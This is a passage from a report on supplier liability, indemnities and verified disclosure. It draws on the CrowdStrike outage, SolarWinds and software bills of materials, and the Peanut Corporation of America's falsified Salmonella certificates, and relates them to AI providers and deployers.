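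The downloads took place in 2021 and 2022, before Anthropic indemnified anyone. Early in 2024, soon after its indemnity took effect, the company began to buy printed books in bulk and scan them. By then authors had sued several AI companies, and Anthropic could expect to be sued too, whether or not it protected its customers. This direct liability gave it a strong reason to change its sources, and the indemnity could have added only a little to that. The timing is therefore weak evidence that a promise to pay makes a provider more careful.

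The settlement is evidence that copyright law can impose a large cost on a provider without relying on contracts. The sum equals 750 of the $2 million judgments in the example above. It is also evidence that Anthropic can pay claims of that size, which makes its indemnity more credible. The authors gave up claims over how Anthropic had obtained and used their books, but not claims over what Claude produces, so a customer sued over an output would still need the indemnity.

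## Software suppliers: the CrowdStrike outage and bills of materials

Software companies have long sold their products under the kind of contract that AI providers now use, with an indemnity for intellectual property and a cap on most other claims. In July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike caused a loss large enough to show how such a contract works when the product itself fails. Verifiable disclosure between suppliers and business customers has also been tried longest in software, because the US government spent several years asking its suppliers for lists of components and signed statements about how they develop software.

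### The update of July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for attacks. The company updates the sensor by releasing new versions of its code and, much more often, by sending out small files of detection rules that describe suspicious behavior.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a new type of rule that the company introduced that February. The rule's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of the new type accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read it. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Because the sensor runs in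 the core of the operating system and loads early in startup, many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

Several checks had missed the mismatch. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the last field. The tool that validated new rules was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the first rule of the new type but did not require the same test for later ones. Microsoft's certification program had tested the sensor with the rule files current at the time. The certificate was accurate, but it did not cover files that CrowdStrike sent out afterward, including the one that caused the crash.

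CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had reached 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online ten days later. Gizmodo reported an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion.

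### What the contract left with the customers

The standard terms that CrowdStrike publishes leave a customer with little to claim.

| Term | What it provides | Effect after an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The product will operate without error | CrowdStrike must try to fix the error, or end the license and refund the unused fees |
| Indemnity | Defense against claims that the product infringes intellectual property | None |
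| Excluded losses | Neither side owes lost revenue, lost profits or consequential damages | Rules out most of what an airline loses when it cancels flights |
| Liability cap | The fees for that product over the subscription term | Limits whatever claim remains |

CrowdStrike's liability cap is somewhat higher than the 12 months' fees common in AI contracts, since its subscriptions usually run for one to three years. Its indemnity is as narrow as the ones in those contracts.

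Delta Air Lines lost more than any other US airline. It canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, minus $50 million saved on fuel. A lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta negotiated its own agreement, which may differ from the standard terms, but on the lawyer's figure it would recover less than 2 percent of its estimated net loss.

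A supplier that expects to pay 2 percent of its customers' losses has little financial reason to prevent them. Suppose that releasing rule files in stages costs $5 million a year and prevents an outage that would otherwise have a 1 percent chance each year of costing customers $5.4 billion. The precaution is worth $54 million a year to the customers but saves the supplier only about $1.1 million a year in expected damages. Full liability might not have been enough either, because the $5.4 billion in losses came all at once and exceeded CrowdStrike's entire revenue of about $4 billion in the fiscal year of the outage.

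### Delta's way around the cap

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike "cut corners, took shortcuts" and circumvented the testing it advertised. Besides breach of contract, Delta alleged gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud, a product defect and deceptive business practices. Most of these claims are meant to avoid the contract's limits on liability. Courts often refuse to enforce a liability cap in favor of a company that was grossly negligent, meaning it failed to take even slight care.

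In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed some of Delta's claims and let others proceed, including gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. The trespass claim also survived. It rests on the allegation that the update bypassed safeguards on Delta's systems (ch-aviation, 2025). If Delta proves that it never authorized such updates, it has a claim that does not depend on the contract's terms on defective products.

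CrowdStrike's defense is partly about causation. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, both CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of offers of help. Other airlines recovered sooner, so the argument is at least plausible for the later days of the disruption. The dispute is an example of two-sided moral hazard, because CrowdStrike controlled whether the machines crashed and Delta controlled how quickly it could restore them.

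The two companies were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter that ended April 30, 2026, almost two years after the outage. No court has yet decided whether the cap holds.

A federal court dismissed passengers' class action against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services. According to the order as quoted by CrowdStrike, this applies even when the defendant is a supplier and not an airline. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May 2026. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that Delta's passengers can pursue some of their claims against the airline itself. Like Air Canada, Delta has to answer its customers' claims whether or not it can recover any money it pays them from its supplier.

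Customers' own insurers covered some of the losses. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United is suing Homesite over a $5 million share of the airline's outage losses and says seven other insurers paid.

### What CrowdStrike paid and what it changed

CrowdStrike recorded outage costs of $60.1 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. It recorded another $18.1 million in the following quarter. The total, about $196 million net of insurance, includes legal and professional fees and is less than 4 percent of the estimated loss to the largest US companies. The company also gave customers packages of extra services. It described its cash settlements with customers as immaterial and entirely covered by insurance, and it reported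 no material costs under its warranties and indemnities.

CrowdStrike nevertheless changed its practices within weeks:

- The sensor now checks how many values it has before it reads one.
- Every new rule goes through testing, including rules of an existing type.
- New rules go first to a small group of machines, then to wider groups, and CrowdStrike withdraws them if problems appear.
- Customers can choose where and when to install rule updates.
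- Two outside companies review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike developed its first fix on the day of the outage and announced the rest by August 6, eleven weeks before Delta sued. Delta had already threatened to sue, so fear of the courts may have contributed to this quick response, but concern for reputation is the more likely cause. Every customer knew at once that the product had failed and who had made it. In Wehrt's model of repeated purchases, this is the condition under which a seller takes care without a warranty. Most customers seem to have stayed, since quarterly revenue was 26 percent higher in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier. But concern for reputation did not prevent the outage. Staged release was a well-known precaution in 2024, and CrowdStrike adopted it for these files only after the failure.

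### Security companies that promise to pay

Since 2014, some security companies have offered "cyber warranties", which go beyond a refund and pay a customer's costs if an attacker gets past the product. Sellers present these warranties as a sign of quality, as in Spence's model.

*Cyber warranties* (Woods and Moore, 2020) reviews the terms of 15 warranties. Ten covered only product defects and offered repair or replacement. The other five covered the consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four of these paid the customer's own costs, such as forensic investigators and notices to affected people, and one paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or third-party claims.

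The exclusions were often broad. A backup company excluded breaches due to weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company covered only attacks by sophisticated, persistent groups, which Woods and Moore found strange, since cruder attacks should be easier to detect. A firm that reviews source code paid only for flaws on a public list of known vulnerabilities. Most of the warranties also required the customer to maintain the product properly without defining proper maintenance. Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transfer too little risk to be a reliable sign of quality, but that customers can learn from the exclusions what a product cannot do.

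Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, used customer reviews to test whether warranties signal product quality. He collected about 13,600 ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers, five of which came with a warranty. Those five averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference is statistically significant if each rating counts as a separate observation, but the comparison is between five products and 26. Three of the five were also among the seven most reviewed. Woods acknowledges that ratings reflect customer service as well as protection, which buyers find hard to judge even after they install a product. The result is consistent with signaling but fairly weak evidence for it. He found no such warranty for any software outside the security industry.

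CrowdStrike, one of the five, has offered a warranty of up to $1 million since 2018. In 2022 its chief executive announced that the company had not paid any claims. Coalition, an insurer that competes with such warranties and has employed Woods, takes this as proof that they are largely marketing, though the lack of claims may also mean that the product was good. The warranty was supposed to show the product's quality, but it covers costs after a security breach. It did not apply to the product's worst failure, the July 2024 outage, because no attacker had broken in.

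### SolarWinds and the component list

The American experiment with disclosure began with an attack on another supplier, SolarWinds, which sold a network monitoring program called Orion to many companies and government agencies. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. When an Orion build began, their software replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor and restored the original afterward. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate and sent it out as an ordinary update in the spring of 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

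In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to demand better evidence from software suppliers. The order called for a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, and an attestation that the supplier follows secure development practices.

Most programs consist largely of components that other people wrote, many of them free, and those components contain others. A software bill of materials lists these components. In July 2021, the US Commerce Department set out seven minimum fields for each entry. The table shows these fields for an invented booking program.

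| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplier of the component | Apache Software Foundation |
| Name of the component | log4j-core |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Other unique identifier | Its address in the public registry of Java packages |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the program's search module |
| Author of the list | The company that makes the booking program |
| Date and time | June 1, 2021, 14:05 UTC |

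A perfect bill of materials would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers hid their code in one of the company's own files. The list would have had the same entries with or without that code.

### How a buyer uses the list

The component in the example, Log4j, is a free program that Java software uses to keep records of events. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in it, soon known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to record specially written text. Typing the text into a search box could be enough. Organizations had to replace Log4j with a corrected version, but many did not know which of their products contained it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the episode in 2022.

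An organization with a list for every product could have worked through the problem in a few steps:

1. Search all the lists for log4j-core in an affected version.
2. Ask the maker of each product that appears whether an attacker can reach the flaw there, since a program may include a component without using the dangerous part.
3. Disconnect or shield the exposed products until their makers supply a corrected version.
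4. Check the next list to confirm that the old version has gone.

Suppliers can use a standard format to mark a product as affected by a vulnerability, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Without that information, a long bill of materials can produce hundreds of false alarms.

A software bill of materials has to include indirect components. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, Google engineers Wetter and Ringland (2021) found that about 35,900 packages in Java's main public registry, more than 8 percent of the total, depended on the flawed code. In over 80 percent of them, Log4j was more than one level down, as a component of a component, and in most it was five levels down.

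People did not always remove the flaw once they knew about it. Sonatype, which runs the registry, reported in 2024 that 13 percent of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, although free corrected versions had been available for almost three years.

### A supplier's word and a signed build record

Federal agencies collected an attestation form signed by the supplier's chief executive or an authorized deputy. The signer stated that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its sources trustworthy, kept records of where its code came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A supplier could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside firm. Otherwise nobody examined the evidence, and the form relied on the law against false statements to the government.

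A signer's potential losses are uncertain. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, alleging that a statement on its website about its security practices was false. A judge let that part of the case proceed in 2024, but the commission dropped it in November 2025, before trial.

A signed build record is narrower in scope and is generated automatically during the build. The build service takes a version of the source code, builds the program, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. It records the hash, the source version and the build instructions, and signs the record with a key that the developers cannot use. A buyer computes the hash of the file it received, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature. If a criminal replaced the file on a download site, the hashes will differ. SLSA,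 an industry standard that began at Google, grades such records by how hard they are to forge.

The buyer still has to trust the build service. At SolarWinds the attackers controlled that service, so it might have signed a truthful-looking record of a corrupted program. SLSA's stricter level therefore requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key inaccessible to it. An independent party can also rebuild the program from the same source and compare the results, which would have revealed the swapped file at SolarWinds. This works only if the program comes out identical each time, which for many programs takes extra engineering.

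### How accurate the lists are and who reads them

Software tools generate most bills of materials. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects in nine programming languages. The tools often produced different lists for the same project and omitted components. The researchers also showed that an attacker could exploit the tools' weaknesses to keep a dangerous component off the list.

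The differences between lists affect how well buyers can use them to find known flaws. In *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection*, O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues (2024) used two tools and two formats to generate four lists for each of 2,313 software packages, then scanned the lists for known flaws. The number of flaws found in a package depended significantly on the tool and format used. If a buyer's scan finds no flaws, the product may therefore be safe or the list may be poor. Both studies tested lists that outsiders generated for open-source software. A supplier that generates the list during its own build should produce a better one, though neither study measured this.

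Evidence on the use of bills of materials comes mostly from surveys. In a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organizations, published in 2022, 47 percent were producing or using them. People who answer such a survey probably care more about the subject than most. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more in 15 countries. They found that many components came without a list, and that tools for reading lists lagged behind tools for making them. Stalnaker and colleagues (2024), in *BOMs Away!*, surveyed 138 practitioners and identified 12 major challenges, including keeping lists current and verifying them. None of these studies measured whether buyers who receive lists have fewer or shorter incidents, which policymakers would need to know.

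If unraveling worked here, suppliers would publish their component lists without a law, but most have not. One reason is that buyers can't easily rank the lists at the time of sale. A buyer of apples prefers 80 apples to 20, but a program with 300 components is not clearly better or worse than one with 200. The list becomes valuable months later, when someone discovers a flaw in one of the components, and by then the buyer has already paid.

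### The rules in late 2026

The US government has largely withdrawn its demand. A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to collect the signed form from their software suppliers and allowed them to ask for a bill of materials as well. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter system, in which suppliers would submit evidence with their forms and the government's cybersecurity agency would check it. President Trump removed those provisions that June, before they took effect. In January 2026 the budget office also rescinded the 2022 memorandum, calling its process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what evidence to demand. It may still use the form and may include a right to the bill of materials in its contracts.

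The government therefore never tested whether checked attestations work better than unchecked ones. Its criticism has some basis, since a buyer learns little about a particular product from a signature on a general form. If each agency makes its own choice, it may ask more relevant questions, but a single agency has less power than the whole government to make a large supplier answer.

One American requirement remains in statute. Since 2023, makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a bill of materials when they apply to sell a new device. The agency reads the bill and can refuse the application.

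The European Union is adding duties for makers through its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it, with a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Makers will have to assess the security of their products, exercise due diligence over components from others, fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and draw up a bill of materials. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

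The Act requires the list to cover at least the top-level components, and makers must show it to the authorities on request but need not give it to customers. Log4j would not have appeared on a top-level list for most of the packages that Wetter and Ringland studied. A maker could still trace the flaw if each of its suppliers kept a list too. The Act also generally excludes services that run entirely in the cloud, and most deployers reach foundation models through such services.

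### Which lessons carry over to models

Model updates are the closest parallel, because a provider can change a model for all its customers in a day, just as CrowdStrike changed its rules. CrowdStrike's remedies would transfer with little change. A provider can release a new version to a small share of traffic first and let deployers stay on the old version until they have run their own tests. Both measures are small burdens compared with the harm they could prevent. But CrowdStrike's experience suggests that a supplier whose contract caps its liability may not adopt them until something has gone wrong.

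Component lists partly work for AI too, and bills of materials for AI already exist. The travel agency could record its chatbot's model and version, the data used to fine-tune it, and the software that connects it to the agency's bookings. If the provider then withdrew that version, or someone found private records in that dataset, the agency would know at once that it was affected.

But the agency cannot tell from the list how the chatbot will behave. Log4Shell was a named flaw in a known range of Log4j versions. Every copy of version 2.14.1 had it, and a replacement was available. No entry in a list of training texts corresponds to a tendency to misstate cancellation terms. Even if the provider traced the tendency to a group of texts, it could not replace them in the finished model as a programmer replaces Log4j. It would have to train the model further or retrain it.

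The CrowdStrike failure was of this kind, even though it involved ordinary software. A list could have correctly included both a rule definition with 21 fields and a sensor that supplied 20 values, and only running them together would have exposed the mismatch. One run on one computer would have been enough, because the crash happened every time. But a model's mistake may appear once in a thousand questions and disappear when the traveler words the question differently. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive error-free answers to questions like those travelers will ask. The tester must repeat this for each new version of the model.

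Outsiders also have fewer ways to check a model's bill of materials than a program's. A software buyer can scan the program and compare the results with the supplier's list, though the scanning tools are imperfect. No comparable scan reliably recovers a model's training data, so outsiders must take the provider's word for its list of data unless the training system kept signed records as it ran. Signatures are more useful for linking a test to a product. If a provider publishes the hash of the model it tested, anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same model. A deployer that uses the model through the provider's servers has no copy, so it must trust the provider or an auditor with access to those servers.

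## The Peanut Corporation of America: false certificates and an insolvent supplier

Like a company that builds on a foundation model, a company that buys a food ingredient cannot see how the supplier made it. But it is easier to test peanut paste for *Salmonella* than to test a model for bad advice. In the 2000s, American buyers of peanut products received laboratory reports from their suppliers and could sue a supplier that sold them contaminated goods. Neither the reports nor the right to sue protected the customers of the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA), whose products caused one of the largest food recalls in US history.

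### From one plant to thousands of products

PCA roasted peanuts and made them into butter, paste and meal, largely for other food companies. Food Safety News' *Meaningful Outbreak 5 PCA Peanut Butter Salmonella Outbreak* puts PCA's share of the industry at 2.5 percent at most, but its plant in Blakely, Georgia, supplied more than 100 firms, many of which sold to others. Kellogg, for instance, used PCA's paste in its Austin and Keebler crackers, so a parent who bought the crackers could not have known that PCA was involved.

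In January 2009, Minnesota health officials found the outbreak strain in an open tub of peanut butter from a nursing home. PCA had made it for a distributor, King Nut. Someone could have contaminated the tub after it was opened, so Connecticut officials tested a sealed one and found the same strain. According to the CDC, Kellogg put its crackers on hold on January 14 and recalled them two days later. On January 28, PCA recalled everything it had made at Blakely since the start of 2007.

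CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) reported 714 illnesses in 46 states. The outbreak put 166 people in the hospital and killed nine, according to *Balancing Nutritional Value and Food Safety in Peanut Butter*. Most people with food poisoning never have a laboratory test, and CDC projections put the true number above 22,000. Other companies recalled more than 3,900 products that might have contained PCA's ingredients.

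### What the certificates left out

A certificate of analysis is a report of laboratory results that a supplier sends with a shipment. It is a kind of attestation. House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009), the record of a hearing that February, includes an account of the process by Darlene Cowart, president of JLA, one of PCA's laboratories:

1. PCA mailed JLA a sample, with a form that listed the tests it wanted.
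2. JLA incubated 375 grams of the sample and ran it through an instrument that detects *Salmonella*.
3. If the instrument found none, JLA issued a negative certificate. If it found signs of the bacterium, JLA warned PCA and ran further tests, which took up to five days.
4. JLA then issued a positive or negative certificate and sent it to PCA alone.

JLA tested about 1,000 samples from PCA between January 2007 and September 2008 and confirmed *Salmonella* in ten. In all, PCA received 12 positive results from June 2007 onward. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of them only after the outbreak, when it used its powers under a bioterrorism law to obtain the company's records.

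PCA got around this process in several ways.

| What PCA did | Evidence | What would have prevented or exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped before the results arrived | In October 2008, a JLA official told the plant manager, Samuel Lightsey, about a confirmed positive and learned that the goods were on a truck to Utah | A rule that the buyer accepts nothing until the laboratory has released it |
| Retested contaminated goods | After a positive result and two negative ones, PCA's president, Stewart Parnell, told Lightsey to "turn them loose" | A record of every test on the lot, open to the buyer |
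| Changed laboratories | PCA stopped sending JLA most of its samples after a confirmed positive in August 2008 | The same record, covering all laboratories |
| Invented certificates | Prosecutors proved that some certificates described food as free of pathogens when nobody had tested it or the tests had found pathogens | Results sent directly from the laboratory to the buyer |

Even a complete set of honest certificates would have had a weakness, because PCA chose the samples. Cowart testified that JLA did not know how the company took them. A supplier that picks its own samples can obtain an accurate certificate even if its plant is contaminated. Similarly, a model provider that picks its own test questions can obtain an accurate but uninformative score.

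Retesting is misleading because *Salmonella* is spread unevenly through dry food. Stephen Sundlof of the FDA told the committee that a laboratory can test the same product several times and miss the bacterium. Suppose a test detects *Salmonella* in a contaminated lot one time in five. If the maker tests the lot twice more after a confirmed positive, the chance that at least one retest comes back negative is 96 percent. A maker that ships after any negative retest would therefore ship nearly every contaminated lot it catches.

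The buyers could also have asked PCA for its test results. Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearings, criticized three of its customers for never doing so. But they could not have relied on an answer from a seller willing to lie. King Nut's president, Martin Kanan, said that when he asked Parnell in January 2009 whether PCA had ever had problems with *Salmonella*, Parnell told him no. Grossman's argument that a seller's silence reveals bad quality depends on sellers being unable to lie, and the buyers' paperwork did not prevent PCA from lying.

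Several members of Congress wanted laboratories to report every result to the FDA. Charles Deibel, whose laboratory had also tested for PCA, objected that companies would then test less. Sundlof shared the concern, since no federal rule required peanut companies to test at all. Polinsky and Shavell found this effect in their model of mandatory disclosure, and a duty to test as well as to report would avoid it. In 2011 Congress let the FDA order recalls and gave it wider access to companies' records, but did not require companies to report every positive test.

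### An audit the supplier paid for

Buyers also relied on audits of the Blakely plant. PCA chose and paid the auditing firm, AIB, which rated the plant "superior". *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (2009) quotes an e-mail that an AIB auditor sent Lightsey on December 22, 2008, before an inspection: "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor." The auditor added that they needed to get the plant ready.

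Stupak presented the "superior" rating as the result of that inspection. But Food Engineering's *FDA recalls continue on salmonella* dates AIB's report on Blakely to March 2008, so the e-mail may concern a later visit. The e-mail is still evidence that the auditor gave notice of inspections and saw preparing the plant for them as part of his job.

The audit was also narrow: a standard review of manufacturing practice that cost about $1,000, whereas AIB's most thorough audit cost $20,000 to $30,000. PCA's largest customers did not have the plant tested for *Salmonella*, and their auditors did not ask for the company's own test results. According to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), Representative Henry Waxman pointed out that an earlier audit had listed no critical control points, the steps at which a manufacturer kills or keeps out a hazard.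 A buyer who read that audit closely could still have seen that PCA had no plan for killing *Salmonella*.

Nestlé sent its own employees instead. At Blakely in 2002, they found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for dealing with *Salmonella*. In 2006 they found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company. Each audit took a day and cost about $1,800. Kellogg estimated its losses from the recalls at $65 million to $70 million, so a similar audit would have been worth the money if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by one in 36,000.

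Kellogg therefore had a strong financial reason to check, but it believed it had already done so. Its chief executive, David Mackay, said the company had relied on outside audits, suppliers' certificates, and its own ingredient tests and risk assessments. A false certificate can be worse than none, because without one the buyer might have inspected the plant.

Nestlé's findings did not help other buyers, because its audits remained private until Stupak's committee released them in 2009. Nestlé had no reason to pay for its competitors' safety, and small buyers could not afford their own inspectors. Mackay proposed an FDA inspection that every buyer could rely on, so that buyers would not have to repeat one another's work. If PCA's 100 direct customers had shared the cost of one $30,000 audit, each would have paid only $300.

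However, an independent inspector also has to look for the relevant hazard. Georgia's agriculture department, which PCA did not pay, inspected the Blakely plant nine times between 2006 and 2008, twice on behalf of the FDA, but never tested for *Salmonella*. According to Representative Bruce Braley, one of these visits was on June 10, 2008, the day PCA sent a laboratory a sample that turned out to be contaminated.

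### Changing who pays the auditor

We can't tell from one plant how much the auditor's conflict of interest mattered, since PCA might have deceived an independent auditor too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator requires certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

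The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and they could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Auditors and factories both told the researchers that a factory could buy a report.

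The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size. One kept the existing system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
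- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', and ranged from about $700 to $1,050.

The researchers also had engineers check some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported levels between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of the factories, while the engineers found levels in that range at 19 percent. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

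| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports by about 80 percent but did not eliminate them, as the second and third rows show. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the program.

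The factories also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation is a measure of how much readings usually vary). The dirtiest factories cut the most, and they had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of nearly 10 percent of the factories that submitted audits. Accurate reports would have had less effect without a regulator ready to act on them.

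The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot establish how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and checks would do less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. Food buyers, for example, might not agree on a central fund. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the PCA case that who pays an auditor affects the report, and the same issue will arise with auditors of AI systems.

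### Claims against a bankrupt company

PCA filed for bankruptcy on February 13, 2009, two days after Parnell and Lightsey refused to answer the committee's questions. The company reported assets and debts of between $1 million and $10 million each. In 2010, a federal judge in Virginia approved dividing about $12 million from PCA's insurer, Hartford, among more than 100 victims and their families.

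| | Amount |
|---|---|
| PCA's assets | $1 million to $10 million |
| Insurance money for victims | About $12 million |
| Kellogg's estimated recall losses | $65 million to $70 million |
| Losses for which the criminal court held Parnell accountable | $100 million to $200 million |
| Estimates of the total loss | More than $1 billion |

The last three figures overlap, but each far exceeds what PCA had. Even if all its assets and insurance had gone to Kellogg, they would have covered about a third of that one customer's loss. In practice, other creditors had claims on the assets, and the insurance went to the people who fell ill. PCA's business customers had to absorb most of their losses, however strong their legal claims were.

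PCA's small size also weakened its incentive to hold back contaminated lots before the outbreak. If shipping a contaminated lot had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $10 million, but a company with only $10 million in assets would expect to lose at most $100,000. It would gain by shipping any lot worth more than that. Insurance did not solve the problem, since an insurer that never sees the test results cannot respond to a positive one by charging more or refusing to renew the policy.

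Victims could also seek compensation from the companies whose names were on the packages, because US product-liability law generally holds manufacturers liable for harm caused by contaminated ingredients in their products. Stupak argued that these companies were responsible for what they sold. Unlike PCA, they had a reason to take care because of their potential losses. After the outbreak, Kellogg began to audit suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself and to require them to test their plants for contamination.

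### Prison for a seller who cannot pay

Prosecutors charged Parnell and three others in February 2013 and secured convictions for fraud the next year. Bloomberg Law's *The 11th Circuit Upholds Longest Sentences Ever Imposed In Food Safety Prosecution* describes the case as essentially about PCA's lies to its commercial customers, above all in the certificates. In September 2015, Judge W. Louis Sands sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. His brother Michael, a food broker who worked for PCA, received 20 years, and Mary Wilkerson, the plant's quality assurance manager, received five for obstructing justice. Lightsey and another manager also went to prison. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2018, and a ruling in August 2025 left both brothers in prison,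 according to Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal* (2025).

Prison can deter a seller whose company has nothing left to lose, because an owner cannot escape it through bankruptcy or insure against it. It also punishes the people who made the decision. But it does not compensate anyone, and its effect depends on how likely managers think they are to be caught. According to Food Safety News' *Peanut Corporation of America from Inception to Indictment* (2013), the offenses in the indictment went back to 2003. They were exposed only after an outbreak six years later.

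The charges also required proof that the defendants knew what they were doing. Managers who fear prison might stop falsifying certificates, or might avoid ordering tests whose results would be incriminating. They are less likely to avoid the tests if the law or the buyer requires them.

Evidence that the sentences deterred others is thin. KQED's *Peanut exec gets 28 years in prison for deadly salmonella outbreak* quotes the opinion that they put "a very big chill" in corporate boardrooms, but that is only an impression. Another peanut company, Sunland, caused a *Salmonella* outbreak in 2012, although the bankruptcy and the criminal investigation had been public since 2009. The FDA found that Sunland had shipped nut butter from lots that its own tests had shown to be contaminated. That outbreak came three years before the sentences, so it does not show whether long prison terms deter companies.

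### Whether either instrument could have repaired the other

Independent proof would probably have been enough, even without a better guarantee. Nestlé's own employees inspected PCA's plants and Nestlé refused to buy, so it did not need a promise from PCA. If someone other than PCA had taken the samples and the laboratories had sent their results to the buyers, the buyers could have refused contaminated lots and would have had much less to claim for. The same results could also have improved the guarantee. An insurer that received them could have raised PCA's premium or withdrawn its cover, which would have given a company with few assets a reason to clean its plant.

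A stronger promise from PCA would not have been better evidence of safety, because promising to pay $100 million would not have given the company any more to lose. It might also have reassured buyers who did not check PCA's finances. A promise from a wealthier company would have been worth more, but wealth does not guarantee safety either. In 2007, peanut butter from a plant owned by ConAgra, one of the largest US food companies, caused a *Salmonella* outbreak that sickened more than 400 people. The plant was about 75 miles from Blakely.

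In an AI supply chain, the firm most like PCA is probably the small specialist that builds a chatbot on a large provider's model and sells it to travel agencies, rather than the provider itself. The specialist may have few assets, and it can choose which tests to run and which results to pass on. An agency that accepts both its indemnity and its test report relies on one firm for both compensation and honest reporting. The agency would be better protected if the tester reported to it directly and an insurer with enough money to pay claims backed the indemnity.

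## Ground-beef testing and restaurant grades: verified information in food

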